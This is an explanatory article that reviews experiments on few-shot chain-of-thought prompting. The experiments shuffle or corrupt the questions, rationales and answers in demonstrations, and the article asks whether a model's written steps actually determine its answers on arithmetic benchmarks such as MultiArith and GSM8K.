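# Do chain-of-thought rationales support the final answer? Evidence from shuffled few-shot prompts

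## Few-shot reasoning prompts and the two causal questions

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. In-context learning is the model's ability to take up a task from examples in its input, without any change to those parameters. The user writes a few solved examples, called demonstrations, and adds an unsolved one for the model to complete. The whole input is called the prompt. Since 2022, many prompts have also included a rationale in each demonstration, meaning the written steps between the question and its answer. Models given such demonstrations write their own steps before answering, and they answer hard problems better. To test whether the answers are based on those steps, researchers have rearranged parts of the demonstrations so that the steps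 and answers no longer match.

### Prompts with and without rationales

A standard few-shot prompt shows example questions with only their answers. A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt adds a rationale between each question and its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compare the two in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their demonstration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. In the test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the demonstration gave only the answer, 11, the model answered 27. When the demonstration also spelled out 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

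Wei and colleagues used eight hand-written demonstrations for most of their arithmetic tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the rationales more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. The gain appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models of that generation wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and they did worse than with demonstrations that gave only the answers.

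A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations. Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" before the answer and got far better results than with the question alone. So models already have some ability to reason in steps after training, and whatever demonstrations contribute adds to that ability.

Wei and colleagues read 50 rationales that ended in a correct answer and found all but two logically and mathematically sound. This doesn't show that the model used the rationales to reach its answers, because it could have reached them by some other route and still written sound rationales.

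### The notation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, write a demonstration as a triple (q, r, a) of question, rationale and answer. Let X stand for all the demonstrations in the prompt, and let q, r and a without an index stand for the test question and for the rationale and answer that the model produces. Then

P(r, a | X, q) = P(r | X, q) · P(a | X, q, r)

The left side is the probability that the model writes rationale r and then answer a, given the demonstrations X and the test question q. P(r | X, q) is the probability that it writes r given the same input. P(a | X, q, r) is the probability that it then writes a, given the demonstrations, the question and its own finished rationale.

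The equation is the product rule of probability, so it holds for any model that writes its rationale first. It would hold even if the model ignored its rationale and P(a | X, q, r) did not depend on r, so it does not show that r influences a. The demonstrations also appear in both factors, so they can affect which steps the model writes and how it then uses them.

Wei and colleagues also tried demonstrations that gave the answer before the rationale, so the model had to answer before writing any steps. Accuracy was about the same as with no rationales. This counts against the idea that rationales in the prompt merely call up relevant knowledge, since the same text was present in either order. It suggests that the answer benefits from steps that come before it, but the change altered both the demonstrations and the model's own output, so their effects cannot be separated.

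### Three shuffles

Three demonstrations, shortened here from the prompt of Wei and colleagues, are enough to show the method. *What makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh, 2023) alters the same prompt.

- Trees: a grove has 15 trees, and after the workers have planted more it has 21. How many did they plant? 21 − 15 = 6. The answer is 6.
- Cars: 3 cars stand in a car park and 2 more arrive. How many are there? 3 + 2 = 5. The answer is 5.
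- Chocolates: Leah had 32, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. How many are left? 32 + 42 − 35 = 39. The answer is 39.

A shuffle moves one of the three parts to a different demonstration and leaves the other two together. In the table below, each demonstration takes its moved part from the next one in the list, and the last takes it from the first.

| Prompt | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Demonstration 3 |
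|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Trees; 21 − 15 = 6; answer 6 | Cars; 3 + 2 = 5; answer 5 | Chocolates; 32 + 42 − 35 = 39; answer 39 |
| Shuffled questions | Cars; 21 − 15 = 6; answer 6 | Chocolates; 3 + 2 = 5; answer 5 | Trees; 32 + 42 − 35 = 39; answer 39 |
| Shuffled rationales | Trees; 3 + 2 = 5; answer 6 | Cars; 32 + 42 − 35 = 39; answer 5 | Chocolates; 21 − 15 = 6; answer 39 |
| Shuffled answers | Trees; 21 − 15 = 6; answer 5 | Cars; 3 + 2 = 5; answer 39 | Chocolates; 32 + 42 − 35 = 39; answer 6 |

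Shuffling changes only how the questions, rationales and answers in the prompt are paired. The items themselves, the layout of each demonstration and the test question stay the same. The pairings determine three things: whether the rationale addresses its question, whether the stated answer is the one the rationale reaches (rationale-answer consistency), and whether the answer is correct for the question.

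| Prompt | Question-rationale link | Rationale-answer link | Question-answer link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | kept | kept | kept |
| Shuffled questions | broken | kept | broken |
| Shuffled rationales | broken | broken | kept |
| Shuffled answers | kept | broken | broken |

Each shuffle breaks two of the three links between question, rationale and answer. No shuffle can break only one, because if the rationale fits the question and the answer fits the rationale, the answer also fits the question. A drop in accuracy under any single shuffle therefore has two possible causes, and only a comparison between shuffles can begin to separate them. For instance, rationales still match their answers when the questions are shuffled, but not when the rationales or answers are. A moved answer can also be correct by chance, which is rare with numbers like 6, 5 and 39 but common when the only answers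 are yes and no.

### Two causal questions

A shuffle changes the demonstrations X but not the test question q, so it measures how the demonstrations affect the model's output. It does not measure the effect of the model's own rationale r. To measure that, a researcher holds X and q fixed, replaces r with a different rationale, and checks whether P(a | X, q, r) changes, as in experiments that edit a half-finished response.

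Two imaginary models show how much these effects can differ. The first, the calculator, ignores demonstrations, works each problem out in writing, and reports the result at the end of its text. Given 7 + 5, it writes "7 + 5 = 12" and answers 12, whether the demonstrations are intact, shuffled or missing. If that text is edited to "7 + 5 = 13", it answers 13. A researcher who ran only the shuffling experiment would find no effect and might conclude that rationales don't affect the answer, even though the rationale completely determines this model's answer.

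The copier reproduces whatever relation between the parts it finds in the prompt. After intact demonstrations, it behaves like the calculator. After demonstrations with shuffled rationales, it writes a sum from an unrelated story, then gives the right answer from the question alone. Replacing that sum with any other leaves the answer unchanged. The demonstrations have a very large effect, and part of that effect is that the answer no longer depends on the rationale.

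The copier also shows why accuracy can mislead. If it can solve the problem without writing out the steps, shuffling the rationales in the prompt leaves its score unchanged, even though the rationales it writes are now worthless. When the answers are shuffled instead, it writes "7 + 5 = 12", then gives some other number and is marked wrong despite a perfect rationale. Real models are presumably neither of these two, but a fall in accuracy under shuffling does not show that a model normally draws its answer from its rationale, and a steady score does not rule it out.

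### The precedent: random labels in classification

Deliberately corrupting demonstrations began with tasks that have no rationale, where a model only labels a text, for example as "positive" or "negative". *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. It used each model with a direct method, which picks the most probable label given the text, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the text most probable, and counted the combinations as 12 models. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (only six for the two largest models), normally with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They compared performance with correct labels, with labels drawn at random from the possible ones, and with no demonstrations.

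Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations with only wrong labels still worked better than no demonstrations, although they lowered the classification score of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J by nearly 10 points. Other changes reduced performance more. Replacing the demonstration texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the real labels with random English words lowered the direct method's performance by 5 to 16. Min and colleagues concluded that the models used the demonstrations to identify the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout, and relied on what they had learned in training to map text to labels.

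Random labels are a milder treatment than they sound, because half of them are correct in a task with two labels. Min and colleagues also noted that the effect varied widely around the average, with GPT-J losing almost 14 points on one set of financial news sentences. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fits a straight line to accuracy against the share of correct labels across 17 classification datasets. In its main set-up, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 31 points from all correct to all wrong. The slope for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, and on a hate-speech dataset the gap between correct and entirely wrong labels reached 80 points with GPT-J. The datasets with the flattest slopes were mostly ones the model could barely do even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much.

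Accuracy can also stay level while the probability a model gives to the correct label falls. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured that probability. Where correct demonstrations had lifted a model above guessing, random ones almost always made its predictions worse, and with the largest model, LLaMa-2 70B, this happened on all nine tasks. Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier experiment showed so little: it relied on accuracy, it stopped at 16 demonstrations although the harm grows with their number, it included only one model above 20 billion parameters, and on some tasks its models may have been close to chance. They also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data, in which the models had to tell two of the researchers apart by their private messages.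 The models did better than chance, so they must have learned the mapping from the prompt.

Most of the replies involve model size. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish recognising a familiar task from learning a new mapping. They measured recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels, and learning by consistently replacing the real labels with arbitrary symbols. Accuracy with random labels was roughly the same at every model size and number of demonstrations. With symbols, it rose steeply with both, and in the largest models, with 32 demonstrations, it was well above the random-label result.

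Flipped labels are a harsher test than random ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that random labels leave a model nothing to learn, so the original answer still counts as correct, whereas consistently flipped labels define a new task. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) swapped "positive" and "negative" in the prompts but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed its prompt would score below 50%. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, while that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Versions of Google's PaLM with extra training on instructions never fell below chance, though the plain versions fell as low as 31%.

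Newer small models do react to inverted labels, though only partly. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations in each of eight tasks. Average accuracy was 79.3% with correct labels and 52.8% with inverted ones. On film reviews, accuracy with inverted labels fell to just under 50%, so the model followed those labels about half the time.

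Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed that pairings matter, though how much varies widely from case to case. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped one pair of labels in the demonstrations for each of three political datasets and left the written definitions correct. Llama-3.3-70B's weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.806 to 0.430 on reports of violence in Pakistan, but only from 0.570 to 0.543 on sentences from party manifestos. Some of that difference must come from how common the swapped labels are, since the manifesto task has 49 labels.

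The other half of the 2022 result, that models take the set of possible answers from the prompt, has held up well. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters on telling dogs from cats. When all eight demonstrations had the opposite label to the test item, accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models put less than 0.2% of their probability on the correct word. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports something similar in models that take audio input. After a true shuffle, which paired each audio clip with another clip's label, the models followed the required answer format just as well as before.

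None of these experiments provides evidence about the effect of a model's own rationale, because a classification prompt contains no rationale. We also can't assume that the small losses found in 2022 carry over to prompts that contain rationales. A model may have learned in training which reviews are positive, but it has to work out the problem about Leah's chocolates for itself, and the demonstrations give it a procedure to imitate as well as labels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) were early to raise this objection, in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*. They found that accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 91.7% to 73.8% with shuffled questions, 43.8% with shuffled rationales and 17.0% with shuffled answers. They used text-davinci-002, the same model whose accuracy fell to 22.5% because it followed flipped labels.

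## Shuffling questions, rationales and answers on arithmetic problems

Zhang and colleagues shuffled parts of their demonstrations to learn which faults in a demonstration hurt a model's performance. This mattered because their method, Auto-CoT, uses demonstrations written by the model instead of by people. The model first solves some questions from the dataset, prompted only to think step by step, and its solutions become the demonstrations. Some of these are bound to be wrong. On MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step word problems, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 128 wrong this way. An appendix to their October 2022 paper reports the shuffling test.

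Machine-written demonstrations can also give an answer even if their steps never reached a result, which rarely happens in hand-written ones. This is possible because the steps and the answer come from separate prompts. In the zero-shot method of Kojima and colleagues, which Auto-CoT borrows, the first prompt gets the model to write its steps. The second repeats the question and the steps and ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model supplies a number.

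### The scores

Zhang and colleagues took the eight demonstrations that Wei and colleagues had written by hand, shuffled the questions, the rationales or the answers, and tested text-davinci-002 on MultiArith with each version. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results. The last three rows of the table come from the same paper's main results and involve no shuffling.

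| Prompt | Accuracy | Correct out of 600 | Change from intact, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact demonstrations | 91.7% | 550 | |
| Shuffled questions | 73.8% | 443 | −17.9 |
| Shuffled rationales | 43.8% | 263 | −47.9 |
| Shuffled answers | 17.0% | 102 | −74.7 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 78.7% | 472 | −13.0 |
| Standard few-shot (no rationales) | 33.8% | 203 | −57.9 |
| Zero-shot, answering directly | 22.7% | 136 | −69.0 |

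The intact score matches the one Wei and colleagues had published, so it may not come from a new run. Kojima and colleagues got 93.0% when they ran the same eight demonstrations, but a difference of about a point hardly matters when shuffling lowered scores by 18 to 75 points. The change in order is also unlikely to explain these falls, because Wei and colleagues had found that reordering whole demonstrations changed accuracy by less than 2% in most tasks.

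All three shuffled prompts scored below zero-shot chain of thought, which uses no demonstrations, only the instruction to think step by step. Shuffled rationales and shuffled answers were clearly worse than no demonstrations. For shuffled questions, the gap is only 29 problems out of 600, and small changes to the instruction can produce a gap of that size. When Kojima and colleagues changed the instruction to "Let's be realistic and think step by step", accuracy dropped from 78.7% to 70.8%. It's safer to conclude that demonstrations with shuffled questions didn't help than that they did harm.

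### Is consistency between rationale and answer critical?

Zhang and colleagues concluded from these scores that "rationale-answer consistency is critical". Shuffling the questions lowered the scores the least, and it is the only shuffle that keeps each answer with its original rationale.

Comparing shuffled questions with shuffled rationales gives the best evidence that the model doesn't mainly need correct answers in its demonstrations. In both prompts, the working under each question belongs to a different problem. Suppose a question about trees, whose correct answer is 6, comes with working about cars, 3 + 2 = 5. With shuffled questions, the demonstration ends in 5, which follows from the sum but is wrong for the trees. With shuffled rationales, it ends in 6, which is right for the trees but doesn't follow from the sum. The model solved 73.8% of the problems when prompted with shuffled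 questions and 43.8% when prompted with shuffled rationales. It therefore scored 30 points higher when the answers it was shown were wrong but matched the working. If it had mainly needed correct answers, it would have scored higher with shuffled rationales.

Consistency alone can't explain these scores, though. Shuffling the rationales and shuffling the answers both break the link from rationale to answer, yet the score was 26.8 points lower with shuffled answers. This happened even though shuffling the answers leaves every rationale under its own question, so the prompt still contains eight sound solutions, each followed by the wrong number.

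A likely reason is that the answer in a demonstration can follow from either the rationale or the question. When the questions are shuffled, the answer still follows from the rationale. Shuffling the rationales leaves the answer correct for its question, and a model can sometimes reach it without useful steps. Shuffling the answers breaks both connections. The three scores fall in this order, which gives the explanation some support, but there are only three of them, and an explanation devised after seeing the scores will usually fit.

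Consistent demonstrations can also give low accuracy. Kojima and colleagues gave the same model demonstrations from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, with every question, rationale and answer correctly matched. Accuracy on MultiArith was 27.0%, lower than with shuffled rationales. They attributed this mostly to the answer format, since the demonstrations gave letters and the test needed numbers. On multiple-choice algebra problems, the same demonstrations gave 31.9%, close to the 33.5% of zero-shot chain of thought.

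The score for shuffled questions is odd. Each demonstration in that prompt follows a question with steps about a different story. A model that imitated this faithfully would answer a question about bagels with a calculation about lollipops, and would get nearly everything wrong. But text-davinci-002 scored 73.8%, far above what it could reach by answering directly, so it must mostly have written steps for the problem it had to solve. Presumably it had been trained on so much text in which solutions fit their problems that eight examples to the contrary made little difference. Yet it had also been trained on plenty of text in which answers fit their solutions, and when the answers were shuffled it followed the eight examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the pattern leading from rationale to answer, which doesn't explain why it didn't follow the mismatch between question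 and rationale.

### A return to answering directly

When the rationales are shuffled, each question keeps its correct answer, but the text between them is irrelevant. If the model had learned to treat that text as filler, it would have had to find the answer from the question alone, much as it does with a standard few-shot prompt, where it scored 33.8%.

MultiArith problems are hard to answer without intermediate steps. A notebook in Amazon Science's *auto-cot*, the code that accompanies the paper, contains a typical case. Ten friends are playing a video game, seven quit, and each remaining player has eight lives. With no room for steps, the model answered 80, the total before anyone quit. With steps, it subtracted the 56 lives of the players who had left and answered 24.

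The score of 43.8% is 10 points higher than the standard few-shot score, a gap too large to be chance. Accuracy therefore fell most of the way, but not all the way, back to the level of direct answering. As a rough illustration, suppose each response was either a proper worked solution, correct 91.7% of the time, or a direct answer preceded by useless text, correct 33.8% of the time. About 17% of the responses would then have to be worked solutions to give 43.8% overall.

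Other mixtures would produce the same score. The model might have written good steps and reached the right result on most of the problems, but then stated a different number as its answer in about half of those cases. If so, it wouldn't have gone back to direct answering at all. We can't tell from the published score which of these happened.

### What the fall under shuffled answers measures

Shuffling the answers lowered performance by 74.7 points, although it changed at most eight numbers in the prompt. Every rationale still solved its question, and every demonstration still ended with "The answer is" and a number. If the model had taken only the layout and the kind of problem from its demonstrations, it would have solved each test problem and reported the result as usual. Models seemed to do roughly that in classification, where random labels lowered performance by at most 5 points.

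The model must therefore have picked up that pairing and reproduced it in its own responses, and in that sense it learned the broken mapping. There was very little to learn, since no rule connects Leah's chocolates with the answer 6. The demonstrations are alike only in that their final number differs from the result of the working.

Like the imaginary copier, the model may use its own rationale differently after altered demonstrations than after intact ones, so the 74.7 points can't be taken as a measure of how much its answers normally depend on its rationales.

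The scoring method makes the 17.0% even harder to interpret. The code from Amazon Science looks for the words "The answer is" and takes the first number after them. It uses the last number in the response only if those words are missing. Assuming that the shuffled prompts went through the same code, a response with correct working but a stray number at the end was marked wrong. The 498 failures could include hundreds of correct solutions. We can conclude little from 17.0% being lower than the 22.7% the model got by answering directly with no demonstrations, because Kojima and colleagues got 17.7% with a slightly different wording of that direct prompt.

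### Sampling error and missing details

Chance in the choice of test problems accounts for only a small part of these differences. For an accuracy p measured on 600 problems, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 600)

This comes to 3.5 points for shuffled questions, 4.0 for shuffled rationales and 3.0 for shuffled answers. The 26.8-point difference between shuffled rationales and shuffled answers has a margin of about 5 points if we treat the two scores as independent. The 4.9-point difference between shuffled questions and zero-shot chain of thought barely exceeds its margin of about 4.8 points.

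These margins don't cover variation from the choice of shuffle. Zhang and colleagues don't describe the permutation or say whether they used the same one for all 600 problems or drew a new one each time. The published code includes the eight intact demonstrations but no shuffled version or script for making one.

This matters because a random shuffle can leave some items where they were. The answers in the eight demonstrations are 6, 5, 39, 8, 9, 29, 33 and 8, with 8 appearing twice. If the shuffle was completely random, an average of 1.25 demonstrations would still have ended with the correct number, and the chance that every answer moved to a new place was about 37%. A prompt with two intact demonstrations may well affect a model differently from one with none. If the experiment used one permutation throughout, the scores also reflect the peculiarities of that permutation.

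A more serious gap is that Zhang and colleagues didn't sort the wrong responses by type of error. Under each shuffle, a response can fail because its steps are wrong or irrelevant, or because the steps are right but the final number doesn't follow from them. Only the second kind of failure is direct evidence that the demonstrations broke the link from rationale to answer. Reading even 50 responses from each condition, as Wei and colleagues did with their intact prompts, would have helped a lot in separating the two.

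The experiment also used one dataset, one model and one set of demonstrations. Its large effects may not be typical, because *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) found smaller effects on other tasks.

### The bake sale and the potatoes

Zhang and colleagues also give an example of a mismatch that arose without shuffling. In the question, Wendy bakes 4 cupcakes and 29 cookies for a school bake sale and takes 24 pastries home, so she sold 4 + 29 − 24 = 9. The model's zero-shot rationale restates the problem twice, then breaks off mid-word in the equation "4 cupcakes + 29 cookies - pastries sold = 24 past". The equation is correct and could have been solved in one more line, but the model's stated answer is 29, the number of cookies.

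The separate prompt for the answer explains this. The working had stopped before it produced a result, so when the second prompt called for a number, the model gave one that already appeared in the text.

The paper then shows what the model wrote when this solution served as a demonstration. In the printed test question, a chef needs to cook 13 potatoes, has already cooked 5, and takes 6 minutes for each, so the answer is 48 minutes. But the printed response is about 15 potatoes, 8 of them already cooked, at 9 minutes each, for which the answer is 63 minutes. Both problems appear elsewhere in the paper, so the example probably includes the wrong question.

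The response closely resembles the bake-sale solution. It restates the problem, introduces an equation, restates the problem again, writes that 8 potatoes plus (15 − 8) potatoes makes 15 potatoes, and gives the answer as 72 minutes. The equation is true but doesn't help solve the problem. 72 doesn't appear in the steps, although it is 8 × 9, the time the chef has already spent. Zhang and colleagues warn that such demonstrations might teach a model to predict "answers without basis".

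The same 15-potato problem appears elsewhere in the paper with different demonstrations. When these included other chef problems in which the model had calculated the time for all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones, it wrote 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 = 135 and answered 135. After demonstrations on other topics, such as photo albums and restaurant bills, it correctly wrote 15 − 8 = 7 and 9 × 7 = 63. So the model copied a wrong method when the demonstrations contained one, and gave an answer with no visible support when they contained such answers.

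The bake-sale case is weaker evidence about consistency than the shuffles. It is a single example, which the researchers picked to illustrate their point. Its rationale also reaches no result, so it can't contradict the answer the way a shuffled rationale does. The model copied the pointless repetition along with the rest, so the empty steps may have done as much harm as the mismatched answer.

### How many wrong demonstrations the model tolerated

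If a mismatch between rationale and answer lowers accuracy, then demonstrations that are wrong without such a mismatch should lower it less. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiArith by varying the number of demonstrations with wrong answers from one to four out of eight. Auto-CoT sorts the questions into eight groups by similarity and takes one demonstration from each. With demonstrations chosen this way, accuracy didn't fall significantly even when half of them were wrong. Wrong demonstrations did more harm when all the demonstrations came from the same group as the test question.

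An earlier experiment in the paper, on the 128 problems that the model had failed without demonstrations, suggests why similarity matters. The model still failed 46.9% of these problems when the prompt contained machine-written solutions to the most similar questions, but only 25.8% when the solutions were to randomly chosen questions. The model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, as with the potatoes, and when several solutions in a prompt repeat a mistake, the model may follow it as if it were the correct method.

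The tolerance for wrong demonstrations fits the idea that consistency matters more than correctness, since many wrong solutions still end with the number that their steps produce. However, the comparison with the shuffles is uneven, because at most half of the demonstrations were wrong in this test, while a shuffle affects nearly all of them. These experiments don't show whether the model would have done just as well with four mismatched answers out of eight. Shuffled questions are a fairer comparison, because nearly every answer was wrong for its question but followed from its rationale. In that test, accuracy fell by 17.9 points.

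### The filter in Auto-CoT

Zhang and colleagues built their conclusion into their method, Auto-CoT, which accepts a machine-written solution only if the question has at most 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rationale has at most five steps. For arithmetic problems with numerical answers, the answer must also appear somewhere in the rationale. The code is a little stricter. It requires the answer to be in the last sentence or among the last ten words, and the rationale to end with a full stop.

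This test is easy to run but loose. The bake-sale solution would pass the answer check because 29 appears in its last line as the number of cookies. The full-stop rule would catch a text that breaks off mid-word, but the printed version of this solution has a full stop after "past", so it isn't clear that the code would have rejected it.

The filter is also not designed to detect errors in the reasoning. In one of the demonstrations that Auto-CoT chose for GSM8K, a shopkeeper named Sloane counts 100 customers on the first day and 50 more than that on the second, and the total by the third day is 500. The rationale wrongly concludes that she counted 500 on the third day, and the stated answer matches it. The correct number is 250.

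With the full set of rules, the average number of wrong rationales among the eight demonstrations fell from 1.3 to 0.3 on MultiArith. On two other sets of arithmetic problems, it fell from 3.3 to 0.7 (SVAMP) and from 5 to 1.7 (AddSub). Some of that improvement must come from the limits on length. The number of wrong rationales also fell, from 3 out of 4 to none, on a task of giving the last letters of four names, where the method doesn't check the answer against the rationale. The paper doesn't report how well the check works by itself, or how accuracy changes when Auto-CoT runs without it.

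## Demonstrations that reason wrongly but keep the form of reasoning

The filter in Auto-CoT can accept a demonstration with faulty steps as long as its answer matches them, as with Sloane's 500 customers. Shuffling can't show how much harm such a demonstration does, because it moves whole rationales and leaves each one internally sound. From late 2022, researchers therefore rewrote the rationales themselves, keeping the step-by-step form but making the steps wrong, irrelevant or disordered. The models they used are now several generations old, so the scores below are only of historical interest, but the experiments separate whether the steps are correct from whether the answer matches them.

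### Invalid steps that reach the stated answer

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) slightly tidied the eight demonstrations of Wei and colleagues. This hardly affected accuracy. They then wrote nonsensical steps for all eight and tested text-davinci-002 on 800 randomly chosen GSM8K problems and the 125 Bamboogle questions, which require combining several facts.

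In the invalid version of the problem about Leah's chocolates, the rationale starts by calculating that her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, which is true but doesn't help solve the problem. It then adds the 35 chocolates they ate to get 45, and subtracts 6, which isn't in the question. The demonstration ends with "The answer is 39", which is correct. In the invalid version of the car park problem, the steps are 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 − 1 = 5.

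Accuracy on GSM8K was 15.4% with a standard few-shot prompt, 48.5% with intact rationales and 39.5% with invalid ones. Wang and colleagues describe the invalid rationales as keeping over 80% of the performance. They kept about 73% of the gain over the standard prompt (24.1 of 33.1 points). Results were similar on Bamboogle, where answers were scored by their word overlap with the correct answer. The score was 20.6 with the standard prompt, 45.2 with intact rationales and 39.4 with invalid ones.

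The model did not imitate the invalid reasoning in the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues read its responses and found that its rationales reached almost all of the correct answers by valid steps. Wrong answers came from the same kinds of mistakes as with intact demonstrations, such as leaving out a step or misunderstanding the question. They also found that the model's rationales included 43.9% of the intermediate numbers in the reference solutions with intact demonstrations and 39.8% with invalid ones.

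From all this they concluded that there was a "low chance" of any systematic difference between the two prompts, but their own figures don't support that. On 196 of the 800 problems, only one prompt led to the right answer, the intact one 134 times and the invalid one 62 times. If the prompts were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. Invalid steps did lower accuracy, though much less than leaving out the rationales did.

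All eight rationales in the full prompt end on the number that the demonstration then states as its answer. That number is correct in seven cases. The exception is the question about Michael's golf balls, where the rationale and the stated answer both give 37, although he has 33 left. Because the rationale and the answer always match, the 9-point loss measures the effect of bad reasoning alone, and the experiment doesn't test the effect of a mismatch.

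### Relevance and coherence

If the steps don't need to be valid, something else about them must help. Wang and colleagues divided each rationale into two components. The bridging objects are the things a solver has to pass through to reach the answer, which in arithmetic means the numbers and equations. The language templates are the words around them, such as "So in total they had". Either component can have two properties:

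- Relevance means that the component comes from the question. The numbers are relevant if they start from the 32, 42 and 35 in Leah's problem, and the words are relevant if they are about Leah, her sister and the chocolates left over.
- Coherence means that the steps are in a workable order, so that no step depends on a later one.

They removed relevance by substituting random numbers or borrowing the wording of another problem's solution, and they removed coherence by shuffling the numbers, the wording or both within a rationale. The table shows a shortened version of Leah's rationale for each change, with text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K.

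| Version | Leah's rationale, shortened | Stated answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 32 + 42 = 74 in total; 74 − 35 = 39 left | 39 | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 − 6 = 39 left | 39 | 39.5% |
| Numbers incoherent | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74, her sister 32; total 74 − 35 = 39; 42 left | 39 | 35.8% |
| Words irrelevant | Patricia's hair: 32 + 42 = 74 inches; 74 − 35 = 39 still to grow | 39 | 32.8% |
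| Numbers irrelevant | 19 + 31 = 50 in total; 50 − 29 = 21 left | 21 | 27.5% |
| Words incoherent | 42 left after eating 32; Leah had 32 + 42 = 74, her sister 35; total 74 − 35 = 39 | 39 | 25.8% |
| Both incoherent | 32 left after eating 74; Leah had 74 − 35 = 39, her sister 35; total 42 | 39 | 23.1% |
| No rationale | | 39 | 15.4% |
| Both irrelevant | Patricia's hair: 19 + 31 = 50 inches; 50 − 29 = 21 still to grow | 21 | 11.0% |

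Wang and colleagues concluded that relevance and coherence matter much more than validity. The scores fit that conclusion, but the invalid rationales are not fully coherent either, since the 6 in Leah's problem doesn't follow from any earlier step. The survey *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2023) overlooks this when it reports that completely wrong rationales work nearly as well "as long as it is coherent". Its advice to secure coherence first is also hard to reconcile with the two lowest scores for rationales, because removing all relevance lowered the score more than removing all coherence.

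The paper doesn't draw a useful comparison between the prompts with incoherent numbers and those with incoherent words. When the numbers were out of order, the last sentence of the rationale contradicted the stated answer in all eight demonstrations. In one, Leah and her sister had "42 pieces left", but the stated answer was 39. When the words were out of order, the equations stayed in sequence, and the last number in the rationale was the stated answer in all eight. If agreement between the answer and the last number before it had mattered most, incoherent words should have done less harm than incoherent numbers. They did more harm, by 10 points, and also did more in two other models.

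A mismatch may still be harmful. With incoherent numbers, the rationale still contains an equation that gives the stated answer, 74 − 35 = 39, and that answer is correct for the question. With incoherent words, the last number matches the answer, but the sentence around it no longer answers the question. In the tree-planting demonstration, 6 becomes the number of trees that were there "originally". Whether such a rationale supports its answer depends on whether we judge it by the number or the sentence. The model often copied this incoherence. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the model's rationales, and 14 had their sentences in an unworkable order.

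### Rationales about something else

Rationales whose numbers and words were both unrelated to the question produced the lowest score, 4.4 points below the score with no rationales. On Bamboogle, however, the model scored slightly higher with such rationales than with the standard prompt, which has none (23.9 against 20.6).

One demonstration pairs a question about Leah's chocolates with a rationale about Patricia's hair. The stated answer, 21, comes from the rationale (50 − 29 = 21), so the demonstration matches the shuffled-questions pattern. With shuffled rationales, each question would keep its correct answer. The same model still solved 73.8% of the MultiArith problems when the questions in its prompt were shuffled.

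The same model was barely affected by this kind of mismatch in one experiment, but its accuracy collapsed in the other. When Wang and colleagues read 20 of its GSM8K responses, 15 had rationales about something irrelevant, often cats and dogs or passengers and buses. GSM8K is harder than MultiArith, which may have made the model easier to mislead. In a shuffled prompt, each mismatched rationale fits another question in the prompt, whereas the rationale about Patricia's hair fits none of them. Zhang and colleagues' shuffle may also have left one or two demonstrations intact. Nobody ran both prompts on the same problems, so we can't choose between these explanations.

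The low score also isn't evidence against the importance of rationale-answer consistency. If a model solves an invented problem about cats and dogs and correctly reports the result, it gets the real problem wrong even though its answer follows from its rationale. The irrelevant demonstrations changed which rationales the model wrote, P(r | X, q). We can't tell from accuracy whether they also changed how it got from a rationale to an answer, P(a | X, q, r).

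### The same prompts with other models

An appendix reports the same experiment on text-davinci-003 (a successor to text-davinci-002), Google's PaLM, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with extra training that included solving arithmetic and factual questions step by step. The scores are again for GSM8K.

| Version | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
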